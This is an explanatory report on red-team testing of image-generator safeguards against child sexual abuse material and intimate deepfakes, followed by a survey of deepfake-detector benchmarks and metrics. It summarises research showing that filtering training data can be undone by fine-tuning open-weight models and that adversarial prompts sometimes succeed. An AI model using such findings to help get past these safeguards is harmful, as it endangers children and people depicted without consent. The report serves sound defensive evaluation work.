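American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess CSAM. The legal definition includes computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child, and altered images of an identifiable child. The law provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it covers only possession, so it is of little use to a tester who sets out to produce the images. The legal status of some wholly fictional images is disputed, but a tester cannot know in advance whether a generator will return a cartoon or something resembling a photograph.

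The law restricts testers less when the images show adults. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing intimate images without consent, so it does not apply to a tester who generates one and keeps it private. State laws may be stricter, and generating the image may still wrong the person shown.

One proposal in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would limit the liability of developers who follow official guidance on finding and removing abuse images in training data. As introduced, it would not protect a red-teamer who deliberately generates an abuse image to see whether the removal worked.

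### The security game

With or without legal protection, testers need to decide what would count as a failure. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*, offer a precise answer. They borrow the idea of a security game from cryptography, in which an attacker tries to win under fixed rules and the chance of winning measures how insecure the system is. Each round has four steps:

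1. The attacker adapts the model M using a method T, which gives a new model M′ = T(M). If the attacker can only send prompts, M′ is the same as M.
2. The attacker draws a prompt p and some initial noise z, the random pattern that the model turns into a picture.
3. The model generates an image x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L, which may be a person or a program, examines the image. The attacker wins if L(x) matches the label the attacker wanted.

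The simplest test counts an attack as successful if the output is CSAM, but an attacker may also want a photorealistic picture, a child of a certain age or the likeness of a particular child. Each extra requirement makes success harder, so a developer who reports that attacks rarely succeeded has to state which requirements the output had to meet.

If r is the chance of winning one round, the formula for repeated attempts gives Q, the number of images an attacker must generate for a 95% chance of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues then turn this into time. If adapting the model takes t₁, and generating and checking one image takes t₂, the model is secure against that attacker when

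t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max,

where t_max is a period that the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years.

This is a very demanding standard. Suppose each image takes ten seconds and the attacker does not adapt the model. To resist the attacker for 20 years, the safeguards would need a Q of about 63 million, which means a success rate below one in 21 million. With a success rate of 1%, similar to the rates OpenAI reports for adversarial prompts, Q is 299 and the attacker needs about 50 minutes, provided nobody suspends the account.

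For an open-weight model, a low success rate before adaptation is not enough. An attacker who has adapted the model once can then generate images with little effort, so the defence has to make the adaptation time, t₁, very long. Creţu and colleagues suggest that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, but with existing methods it takes less than an hour.

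### The experiment on filtered training data

A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content can combine the two to produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing these pictures would work.

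They first compared more than 20 automated methods for finding children in collections of captioned pictures. Each method used the caption, the picture or both. The table shows the most sensitive method of each kind, tested on about 10,000 pictures of people.

| Information used | Pictures of children caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
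| Caption and picture | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The best method for detecting pictures of children missed about 6% of them and wrongly flagged more than a third of the other pictures. It relied partly on a crude keyword search, which could match "brat" inside "celebration". Large image models train on billions of pictures, so a 6% miss rate would leave millions of pictures of children in the training data.

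The researchers used this method to filter two datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). They estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, where the method worked less well. They then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

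The researchers could not legally or ethically ask these models for CSAM, so they used a harmless proxy task that they expected to be about as hard. The models had to depict a child wearing glasses. "Child" was the concept the filter should have removed, and "wearing glasses" stood in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

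Attackers without access to the model's files used either a varied set of prompts written in advance or an automated search for better prompts. Attackers with access could also train the filtered model further on pictures of children. Paid raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

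| Model and attacker | Images needed for a 95% chance of success (CC3M / LAION-Face) | Average apparent age in successful images (CC3M / LAION-Face) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prepared prompts | Baseline | 7.6 / 7.4 years |
| Filtered, prepared prompts | 12 / 9 | 15.0 / 15.4 years |
| Filtered, automated search | 9 / 7 | 14.6 / 13.9 years |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | One more than baseline / same as baseline | 11.3 / 9.9 years |

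Filtering made raters much less confident that the models' images showed a child wearing glasses, and it made the children look several years older. But a figure of 12 images means that 22% to 24% of attempts still succeeded. The change in age is also of limited help, because a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. The attacker needed at most one more image than with an unfiltered model, and the gap in apparent age fell to about three years after adjusting for differences in style and quality. The researchers also personalised models to three child actors and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This last result is weaker because five members of the research team rated ten images per child from each model, so they could have missed a small effect.

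Creţu and colleagues tested whether a perfect filter on the training data would stop a model from producing a filtered concept. They used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained, so the model could not have seen it. Prompts alone never produced Sprigatito, even with 20 written descriptions tried five times each. After fine-tuning, at least 85 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

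Perfect filtering may protect a hosted model whose users can only send prompts, but it does not protect an open-weight one. The result for prompts is also limited, because a hundred independent failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. A Pokémon is also much less similar to the rest of the training data than a child is to an adult, so a model trained on images of many adults might approximate a child more easily.

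Filtering also affected harmless requests. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces include children. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the LAION-Face model more often showed women and mothers as paintings or in other artistic styles. A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on that measure could have missed these effects.

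A detector with fewer false alarms removed some of the side effects on LAION-Face, but on CC3M it led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Developers would have to check concepts that often appear alongside children, just as testers of a prompt filter have to include harmless requests.

### From a child with glasses to an abuse image

The proxy result supports a conclusion about CSAM if the two tasks depend on the same ability, which is plausible here. The filter was supposed to stop the models from drawing children, but raters could see that the models still drew them. A filter that fails when the child wears glasses seems unlikely to work reliably when the child is shown in a sexual scene, provided the model has learned about such scenes from pictures of adults.

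Creţu and colleagues left pictures of glasses in the data, just as a developer who filtered out only images of children would leave in adult sexual images. Many developers also filter out sexual images, and their models might produce images of children easily but explicit content poorly, at least until someone retrained them. To imitate this case, a researcher would have to filter out both children and glasses. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on child filtering alone, but it does not measure the effect of the two filters together.

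The proxy could also make abuse images look easier to produce than they are. Glasses are a small object in a predictable place on the face, while a sexual scene may involve whole bodies, unusual poses and more than one person. An older or smaller model may be able to produce the glasses but not the scene. The proxy could instead make abuse images look harder to produce than they are, because some leave out the face to make the child harder to identify, and a model might produce a convincing body more easily than a convincing face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy covers only images with faces, often without bodies, and that it cannot test poses.

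The researchers are also cautious about what counts as success. Raters disagreed about whether some images showed a child at all, and nobody knows exactly which images offenders would find useful. The researchers suggest interviewing police officers who have worked on such cases. A stricter definition would have raised the figure of 12 images, perhaps by a lot, but would probably have changed the comparison with unfiltered models less.

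Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence is inadequate if getting past it in a proxy test takes only a handful of images, but that needing many images would not prove it adequate. Offenders may have plenty of time and computing power, and may consider a slow generator less risky than obtaining photographs of real abuse.

Proxy tasks are close to useless for testing refusals. A well-trained generator should refuse to make a sexual image of a child but should agree to draw a child with glasses, so its success at the second task doesn't show how reliably it refuses the first. The same is true of prompt filters and image filters, which react to the content that the proxy leaves out. Proxy tasks can show what a model is able to draw, but not what a complete service would let through, which is usually what people want to know about a hosted product.

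Authorised testers could check whether proxy tests give similar results to the real one. Suppose a British organisation ran the real CSAM test and several proxy tests on the same ten models. If the models that did worst with a child wearing glasses also did worst with CSAM, other developers could use that proxy with more confidence. If the two rankings differed widely, researchers would know to look for a better proxy. The testers could publish the comparison without releasing any images or prompts.

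### Synthetic subjects, volunteers and separate tests

When testing for intimate images of adults, testers can use an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. Bouchaud and Semenzin did this in their tests on Hugging Face, and BODYBENCH, a benchmark for protective image noise, also uses synthetic subjects. The test then exposes no real woman, unless the generated face happens to resemble one. But these pictures cannot test a filter that recognises public figures, and a service that detects AI-made uploads might treat them differently from real photographs.

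Invented people do not solve the problem for CSAM. AISI notes that British law bans such material even when the child is entirely synthetic.

Adult volunteers make a more realistic test because the upload is a genuine photograph. The software cannot detect whether the woman in the picture has agreed to the test, so it should treat her photograph like a stranger's. Her consent has to cover the results as well as the upload, so she should know how explicit they might be, who will see them and when the testers will delete them. The testers may be unable to guarantee deletion if they use a commercial service, because the company may keep the upload and the output. A small, self-selected group of volunteers may also lack the range of ages, body types and skin colours needed to find out whether a filter works equally well for everyone.

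Even harmless proxies can raise questions of consent. Creţu and colleagues collected pictures of the three child actors from public social media profiles. They did not publish the children's names or pictures, and they planned to delete the personalised models. They later considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs, and wrote that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents.

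Another approach, which produces no new abuse images, is to test the parts of a safeguard separately. A developer can check whether the model draws children, whether it draws adult sexual content, and, with the image generator switched off, whether the prompt filter blocks requests for CSAM. An organisation that may lawfully hold known abuse images can test whether the image filter recognises them. OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier includes results of this kind.

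Testing the prompt filter and the image filter separately does not show how many harmful pictures would get past both. Suppose the prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the image filter misses 10% of harmful pictures. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful pictures get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if they fail on the same unusual cases. The two filters on Images 2.0 overlapped only mildly in what they missed, but the overlap for CSAM could be larger or smaller. Image filters may also do better on known abuse images than on newly generated ones that look different.

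### The welfare of testers

Somebody has to deal with the images that a direct test for CSAM produces, and the proxy experiment gives an idea of how many there could be. The researchers used prepared prompts to generate 900 images with the filtered CC3M model, and roughly 200 would have counted as successes. At the same rate, a test for CSAM would have produced about 200 abuse images in one part of one experiment, and several people might have had to look at each.

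Testers can avoid generating much of the illegal material by stopping the first time they get past the safeguard. At a success rate of 23%, this would take four or five attempts on average, and a single abuse image would show that the safeguard had failed. They would not learn the exact rate, but a developer doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 25% before fixing the problem. With a strong safeguard, testers have to make many more attempts to learn anything, but few of those attempts produce any illegal material. Stopping early therefore prevents the most exposure to such material when the safeguard is weakest.

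Automated graders can reduce exposure further, though a person still has to check a sample of their decisions. Testers could blur the pictures, remove the colour or show only the part in doubt. They could also limit daily exposure and let staff leave the work without giving a reason.

Recruitment would have to change as well. Creţu and colleagues told their paid raters that the study was a general image-labelling study, and mentioned only at the end that some pictures might be AI-made. That was reasonable for pictures of children with glasses, but people who will see images of sexual abuse need to know and agree beforehand. The UK government has promised that a group of experts in AI and child safety will help design support for researchers. Under the Act, whether authorised organisations must provide counselling, limit working hours or continue support after a project ends depends on the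 regulations and on ministers.

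## Benchmark tests of deepfake detectors

Researchers can test a detector on harmless fakes, such as one actor's face on another actor's body, so they avoid most of the legal problems of testing generators. They can also run the same files through many detectors and rank the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of files for making these comparisons, with scoring rules. Detectors often do very well on one benchmark and badly on another, and even a good score may give a newsroom or platform little idea of how many mistakes to expect.

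### Building and scoring a benchmark

Benchmark builders collect genuine and fake files, label each one, and split the collection in two. Developers train their detectors on one part, and the builders test them on the other. The people and scenes in the test part, and preferably the generators used to make its fakes, should be absent from the training part, because a detector might otherwise succeed by recognising a face or a camera.

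It is easy to make mistakes when separating training data from test data. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that Celeb-DF, a popular collection of celebrity face swaps, exists in three versions. Someone who holds out only one version for testing may have trained the detector on closely related videos from the others. The paper's main test therefore holds out a whole family of datasets.

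The *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires each team to give every unlabelled image a score from 0 to 1. Teams may not train on the test images, look through them by hand, or use one image to help judge another, and they must state their detector's threshold.

The testers then reduce thousands of scores to a few summary figures:

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
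|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of files the detector classifies correctly | If 1% of files are fake, calling everything genuine scores 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine files passed | Treats the two kinds of error as equally bad |
| AUC | How well the scores rank fakes above genuine files | Does not supply a threshold |
| Equal error rate | Error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine files | Testers need the correct answers to find that threshold |
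| Detection rate at a set false positive rate | Share of fakes caught when, say, 1% of genuine files trigger an alarm | The same threshold may give a different false positive rate on other files |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the score and the truth (0 or 1) | Hard to translate into a number of mistakes |

In the earlier example, the detector missed one of three fakes and flagged one of three photographs at a threshold of 0.5, so its equal error rate was one third.

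### The 2020 challenge and its hidden test

In 2020, Facebook completed the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest with a large training set of face-swapped videos. During the contest, a leaderboard ranked entries on a public test set, which contained people who did not appear in the training videos. The organisers kept a second test set of 10,000 videos hidden. It included videos of the same type with new people and videos from outside the dataset, some of which were deepfakes.

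Facebook reported that the best accuracy in its DeepFake Detection Challenge was about 83% on the public test set and about 65% on the hidden one. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that entries that did well on the public set tended to do well on the hidden set. The public leaderboard therefore helped somewhat in choosing between detectors, but it made all of them look better than they were. The contest scored entries by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Answering "50%" for every video gives a log loss of about 0.69, and about 40% of the hidden-set scores were worse than that. Some of those detectors may still have assigned higher probabilities of being fake to fakes than to genuine videos fairly often, but they were much too confident in their wrong answers.

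Later contests have continued to use hidden tests. In the SAFE challenge on synthetic video, described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026), the public set covered 6 of 13 generators and 10 of 21 sources of genuine video. The final score used all of them, which discouraged teams from tuning their detectors to the public set. Because that score included familiar generators, it was probably higher than it would have been on new generators alone.

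The organisers of another contest released their test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed each team one submission. They then ran the leading entries themselves on a second, private set. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major changes in the ranking, which is good evidence that the leaders had not tuned their detectors to the first test. However, even hidden test files become less representative as generators change, as do collections such as Deepfake-Eval-2024, which gathered fakes circulating in 2024.

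### Choosing a threshold in advance

*A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives an example of what AUC leaves out. Suppose a detector gives every fake a score of 0.9 and every genuine file 0.8. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it calls every genuine file fake. A threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups, but the user can only know that after seeing the scores of files already known to be genuine or fake.

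Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested a detector called MAT on face swaps made from FairFace, a demographically balanced collection of photographs. Its AUC was 0.90, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. They recommend AUC for comparing detectors because detectors' scores are on different scales. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing a method to improve, but someone who has to decide whether a particular video is fake also needs a threshold.

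Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. *DFD-Lab* (2026) reports accuracies of 60% to 66% for three detectors on unfamiliar data, but their AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.54, and the detector with the highest AUC had the lowest accuracy. The detectors could barely tell fakes from genuine files, so their accuracy probably reflects an uneven mix of the two in the test.

*Reality Check*, a paper by Schäfer and Steinebach for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, tested how much the choice of threshold matters in detecting fake voices. The researchers took five audio detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a laboratory collection, and tested them on two sets of recordings from social media. In-the-Wild (2022) contains genuine and fake recordings of celebrities. SocialDF (2025) comes mostly from Instagram, and the researchers could still retrieve 967 deepfakes and 503 genuine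 videos.

Researchers usually report the equal error rate for audio detectors, which requires them to find the threshold on the test recordings themselves. Schäfer and Steinebach also tried three thresholds that a user could set beforehand. One was the equal-error threshold from the laboratory data, another was the threshold with the best F1 score on that data, and the third was a probability of 50%. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. These are the results on In-the-Wild:

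| Detector | Equal error rate | F1, laboratory equal-error threshold | F1, laboratory best-F1 threshold | F1, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 62.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 39.6% |
| AASIST | 26.1% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 10.6% | 77.6% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Whisper-based | 22.9% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Nes2Net | 13.7% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 64.8% |

The detector with the lowest equal error rate scored from 64.7% to 88.1% on the same recordings, depending only on the threshold. No rule for choosing the threshold was best for every detector. The 50% threshold was the worst choice for four detectors and the best for AASIST.

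Schäfer and Steinebach emphasise a larger fall in the Wav2Vec2 detector's F1 score, from 91.35% with the threshold found on the test recordings to 64.65% with the 50% threshold. Part of that fall seems to come from a difference in how the scores were calculated. The scores for thresholds found on the test recordings match an F1 for genuine recordings alone, while at least some of the others average the F1 for genuine and fake recordings. Comparing only the preset thresholds is therefore more reliable, and it still shows that the choice of threshold has a large effect.

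The detectors hardly worked on SocialDF at any threshold. The lowest equal error rate was 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The three detectors tested on whole recordings with a 50% threshold labelled every recording genuine, missing all 967 deepfakes. The best F1 with a preset threshold was 53.1%, about four points above chance if the score averages both classes. These results may understate the detectors' accuracy because the deepfakes were videos. If some combined a fake face with the original sound, a detector that correctly labelled the sound genuine was counted as wrong.

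Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found the same problem in a leading speech detector, which had a low equal error rate on familiar data but made many errors when they applied its threshold to new data. Many common ways of rescaling scores without labelled examples leave the files in the same order, so they cannot change the equal error rate. A developer who tracks only that rate therefore cannot tell whether rescaling has repaired the threshold or made it worse.

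The obvious remedy is to fix a threshold before testing and report the errors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own system, used a threshold of 0.5 on all thirteen of its benchmarks. This is closer to real use, but outsiders cannot fully repeat the test because the developer has not released the model's weights.

### What an average over datasets hides

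Researchers often calculate an AUC for each of several datasets and report the average. Suppose that in dataset A every genuine file scores 0.1 and every fake 0.4, while in dataset B every genuine file scores 0.6 and every fake 0.9. The AUC is 1 for each dataset, so the average is also 1. But a platform receives files like A's and B's mixed together, and no single threshold separates the genuine files from the fakes, because B's genuine files score higher than A's fakes. If the four groups are the same size, the AUC for the combined files is 0.75.

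Differences in cameras or compression that are unrelated to fakery can shift scores in this way. Two groups proposed new measures for the problem in 2026, both named Cross-AUC.

In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) use Cross-AUC, which combines the average AUC with the Wasserstein distance between a detector's scores for genuine and fake files. This distance is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If all fakes score 0.9 and all genuine files 0.8, the distance is only 0.1, so a small shift in scores could make the threshold unreliable. On seven benchmark datasets, the average AUC consistently overestimated how well detectors did on the combined files, and Cross-AUC came closer to their actual performance. Most leading detectors did noticeably worse on unfamiliar data and separated genuine from fake files less clearly.

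The distance depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer could increase it by stretching a detector's scores towards 0 and 1, without ordering any pair of files better. The measure is therefore more useful for finding fragile detectors than for ranking developers who know about it and want to win.

Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, compare genuine files from one dataset with fakes from another. For K datasets, with Rᵢ the genuine files in dataset i and Fⱼ the fakes in dataset j, their measure is

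Cross-AUC = (1 / K(K − 1)) × Σ AUC(Rᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

In the example with datasets A and B, A's genuine files against B's fakes give an AUC of 1, and B's genuine files against A's fakes give 0, so Cross-AUC is 0.5. Luo and colleagues used five datasets, which make 20 such pairings. Some of their results, including those for their own detector, SFAM, were:

| Detector | Average AUC within datasets | Average Cross-AUC | Worst pairing |
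|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.623 |
| FFD | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.547 |
| Effort | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.665 |
| SFAM | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.747 |

Luo and colleagues describe substantial drops under their measure, Cross-AUC, but the averages barely change, and FFD's even rises. A shift in scores that lowers the result for one pairing of genuine and fake files often raises it for the reverse pairing, so the two cancel out in the average. The worst pairing therefore tells a buyer much more than the average does. Forensics Adapter had the highest ordinary AUC and came a close second to SFAM on average Cross-AUC, with 0.905. It scored 0.980 with genuine files from one of two datasets and fakes from the other, but only 0.665 with the roles reversed.

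### Compression and enhancement

Almost every file on social media has been compressed, and many have also been shrunk. Pirogov and Artemev tested how such changes affect six open-source detectors. They made over 500,000 fake images from three collections of photographs, using two popular face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. They then compressed the fakes, reduced them to at most 128 pixels, or ran them through software that sharpens faces and smooths out flaws.

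Even before these changes, fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6, according to the paper's summary. Three of the six exceeded 0.6 on SimSwap fakes, and two did on Inswapper fakes. The table gives the AUCs for SimSwap.

| Detector | Original fakes | Compressed | Reduced | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.517 | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.202 |
| MAT | 0.797 | 0.881 | 0.830 | 0.763 |
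| M2TR | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| RECCE | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| CADDM | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| SBI | 0.955 | 0.855 | 0.386 | 0.777 |

SBI was easily the best detector of unaltered SimSwap fakes, but shrinking the images pushed its AUC below 0.5, so it usually gave a fake a lower score than a genuine photograph. SBI is designed to detect traces of one face blended into another, and shrinking an image can erase them.

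Some detectors unexpectedly improved after compression. Pirogov and Artemev describe altering only the fakes, and they suggest that some detectors, including MAT, were responding to the compression itself. On one collection, MAT reached a perfect AUC once the fakes were compressed. Real platforms compress genuine photographs too, so this advantage would disappear there. The test is a good imitation of a fraudster doctoring a fake before submitting it, but testers would have to compress both the genuine and fake images to imitate ordinary circulation.

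Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-verification firm with a commercial interest in showing that free detectors are inadequate. They did not test any commercial detector, so the results do not show that paid products are better. They published their code and images, so others can check the findings.

Developers can make detectors more robust by training them on damaged images. In *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), an entry to the NTIRE contest, a detector without such training fell below an AUC of 0.60 under a combination of blur, noise and compression. A set of detectors trained on damaged images stayed at about 0.70 under extreme damage. At that level, they would still rate a random genuine image as more likely to be fake than a random fake about 30% of the time.

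### When fakes are rare

Many benchmarks contain similar numbers of fake and genuine files, but in most places where people want to use a detector, the numbers are not similar. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and has a false positive rate of 5%, and it checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake. It flags 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged files are fake.

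In general, if p is the share of files that are fake, t the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 files and a detector that always catches 90% of fakes.

| Fake files | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
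| 100 | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A detector can look excellent on a benchmark where half the files are fake and nearly useless on one where 1% are. When fakes are rare, lowering the false positive rate usually helps more than catching the last few fakes. If a detector caught all 100 fakes in a set of 10,000 files but also flagged 5% of the genuine files, only 17% of the files it flagged would be fake.

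NIST's 2025 plan measures how many fakes a detector catches at a false positive rate of 10%, which is too lenient for a setting where fakes are rare. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* uses 1%, which is closer to what a platform would need. Pirogov and Artemev also ran their six detectors on genuine photographs alone, and most of the detectors often gave real faces high scores.

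The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If acting against a genuine file causes harm a, and failing to act against a fake causes harm b, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the file is fake exceeds a / (a + b).

A newsroom may respond to an alarm by phoning the person who sent the video. If publishing a fake does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a fake is above about 5%, so an alarm that is right 15% of the time is useful. Editors can accept many false alarms if they treat each alarm as a reason to investigate, but an editor who rejects footage because of an alarm alone may drop a true story. Fakes may also be more common among the videos a newsroom chooses to check. If a quarter of those videos are fake, 86% of the alarms are right.

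A court usually has one disputed file and other evidence about it. This detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files, so an alarm multiplies the odds that the file is fake by 18. If the other evidence put the probability of a fake at 1%, the alarm raises it to 15%; if it put the probability at 50%, the alarm raises it to 95%. An expert who tells the court that a 90% detection rate means a 90% chance of fakery is wrong in both cases. Courts also need error rates for files like the disputed one, since a rate measured on clean studio video has little bearing on a phone recording that several people have forwarded. Unlike an editor, a court cannot simply prefer one kind of error, because rejecting a genuine recording could remove the evidence that would clear a defendant, and accepting a fake could convict one.

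If people upload 10 million files a day to a platform and 1% are fake, the example detector raises 585,000 alarms a day. At a minute each, checking them would take about 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, about 200 people would be enough. A platform that removes files automatically needs a still lower false positive rate, because at that rate it would wrongly remove thousands of real files a day. A platform that only sends flagged files for a second automated check can accept more errors.

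False positives are a particular risk when police use detectors to separate AI-made abuse images from photographs of real children. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, officers may find up to a million child abuse images on a single seized phone. If nearly all were genuine, a 5% false positive rate would label about 50,000 photographs of real abuse as synthetic. Investigators who set those aside might never look for the children in them.

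### Government evaluations

Buyers have trouble comparing detectors because companies choose their own measures and test files. The UK government's *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study of the British market by the company PUBLIC, identified this as one of the industry's problems, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*. A government can help by testing every company's detectors on the same hidden files.

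Britain started with a deepfake detection contest in 2024. Teams had eight weeks and about two million genuine and synthetic files for training and testing, and they submitted 17 entries. The organisers concluded that files closer to real operational work would have helped. For a later project on a government detection tool called EVITA, they put less emphasis on volume and built a reusable "gold standard" test set, which can also be used to test detectors of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

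In February 2026, the Home Office announced a framework for evaluating detectors against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation (*Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*). The government wants to use it to find gaps in detection and then set expectations for industry. The month before, it had funded a four-day challenge hosted by Microsoft, with more than 350 participants and scenarios that included victim identification, election security and forged documents. A time limit and partly altered files make such an exercise more realistic than a leaderboard. However, it tests the people as well as the software, so a good result cannot be credited to the detector alone.

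The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published two weeks after the announcement, said the framework had launched but its results were still to come. The government has not said in these announcements which false positive rates it will accept. A single pass mark would be a mistake because platforms and police forces have different needs. Reporting the detection rate at several false positive rates, separately for each kind of file, would let each user work out how many false alarms to expect.

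American progress has been slow too. NIST planned its image-detection test in March 2025, but in autumn 2026 it still listed its image and audio detection challenges as "coming soon". The pilot results it had published, in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), were about text. The image plan also promises to anonymize the teams in the final report, which may encourage companies to take part but prevents buyers from using the results to choose a product.

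The US Department of Homeland Security included deepfake detection in RIVR-2, a round of tests of remote identity checks. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the department plans to publish results with names attached in the next round, RIVR-3. Those results should be most useful to banks and others that verify customers by selfie, since a detector that works on selfies may not work on political videos or cloned voices.

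## Keeping test sets current as generation methods change

A detector's score applies only to fakes like those in the test, and people keep changing how they make fakes. FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, is still a standard training and test set, although it predates today's text-to-video generators.

### Why a test set ages

New generators leave different traces from older ones. Many image generators build a picture in compressed form, then expand it into pixels with a decoder, which leaves a pattern detectors can learn. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the company BitMind reports that its image detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on every generator of this kind in a panel of 21. On Hourglass, which produces pixels directly, its AUC was 0.856. The missing decoder may not be the whole explanation, because the detector did well on some other generators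 without one. Still, a test set with no generator like Hourglass would not have revealed the weakness.

Developers also train on public test data or use it to choose between designs. *DailyBench* (2026) describes a detector with 98.5% accuracy on GenImage, a popular older benchmark, and 57% on images from newer generators. *Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that GenImage's genuine images are JPEG files and its fakes are PNG files, so a detector can score well by learning the file format.

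Misuse takes new forms too. Older video collections consist largely of face swaps. People now also turn a single photograph into a talking avatar, generate whole scenes from text, or alter an object without changing any faces.

Finally, platforms change how they shrink and compress files. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saved the same genuine photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression. The scores from a simple version of their detector typically shifted by about 0.9 standard deviations. A platform that changes its compression could therefore change a detector's false positive rate even if the fakes stayed the same.

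### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* to test how well detectors work on fakes in real circulation. The files came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages, though nearly 79% of the material was in English. Some came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that journalists and fact-checkers used from April 2024 and the public from September. Others were posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. People mostly submit files they are unsure about, so the collection probably contains more difficult cases than an ordinary social media feed.

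Seven people labelled the files as real, fake or unknown. They looked for the original source or a fact-checker's article, and examined each file for signs of AI. An image with at least three kinds of sign, such as waxy skin or misspelled text, counted as fake. They assumed face swaps made in 2023 or later used AI, and labelled older swaps unknown. They called a recording they could not trace fake only if it had an audible or contextual oddity and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. They left unknown files out of the benchmark.

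Chandra and colleagues then tested three open-source detectors for each medium and compared the results with those on the detectors' original test data.

| Medium | Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
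| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

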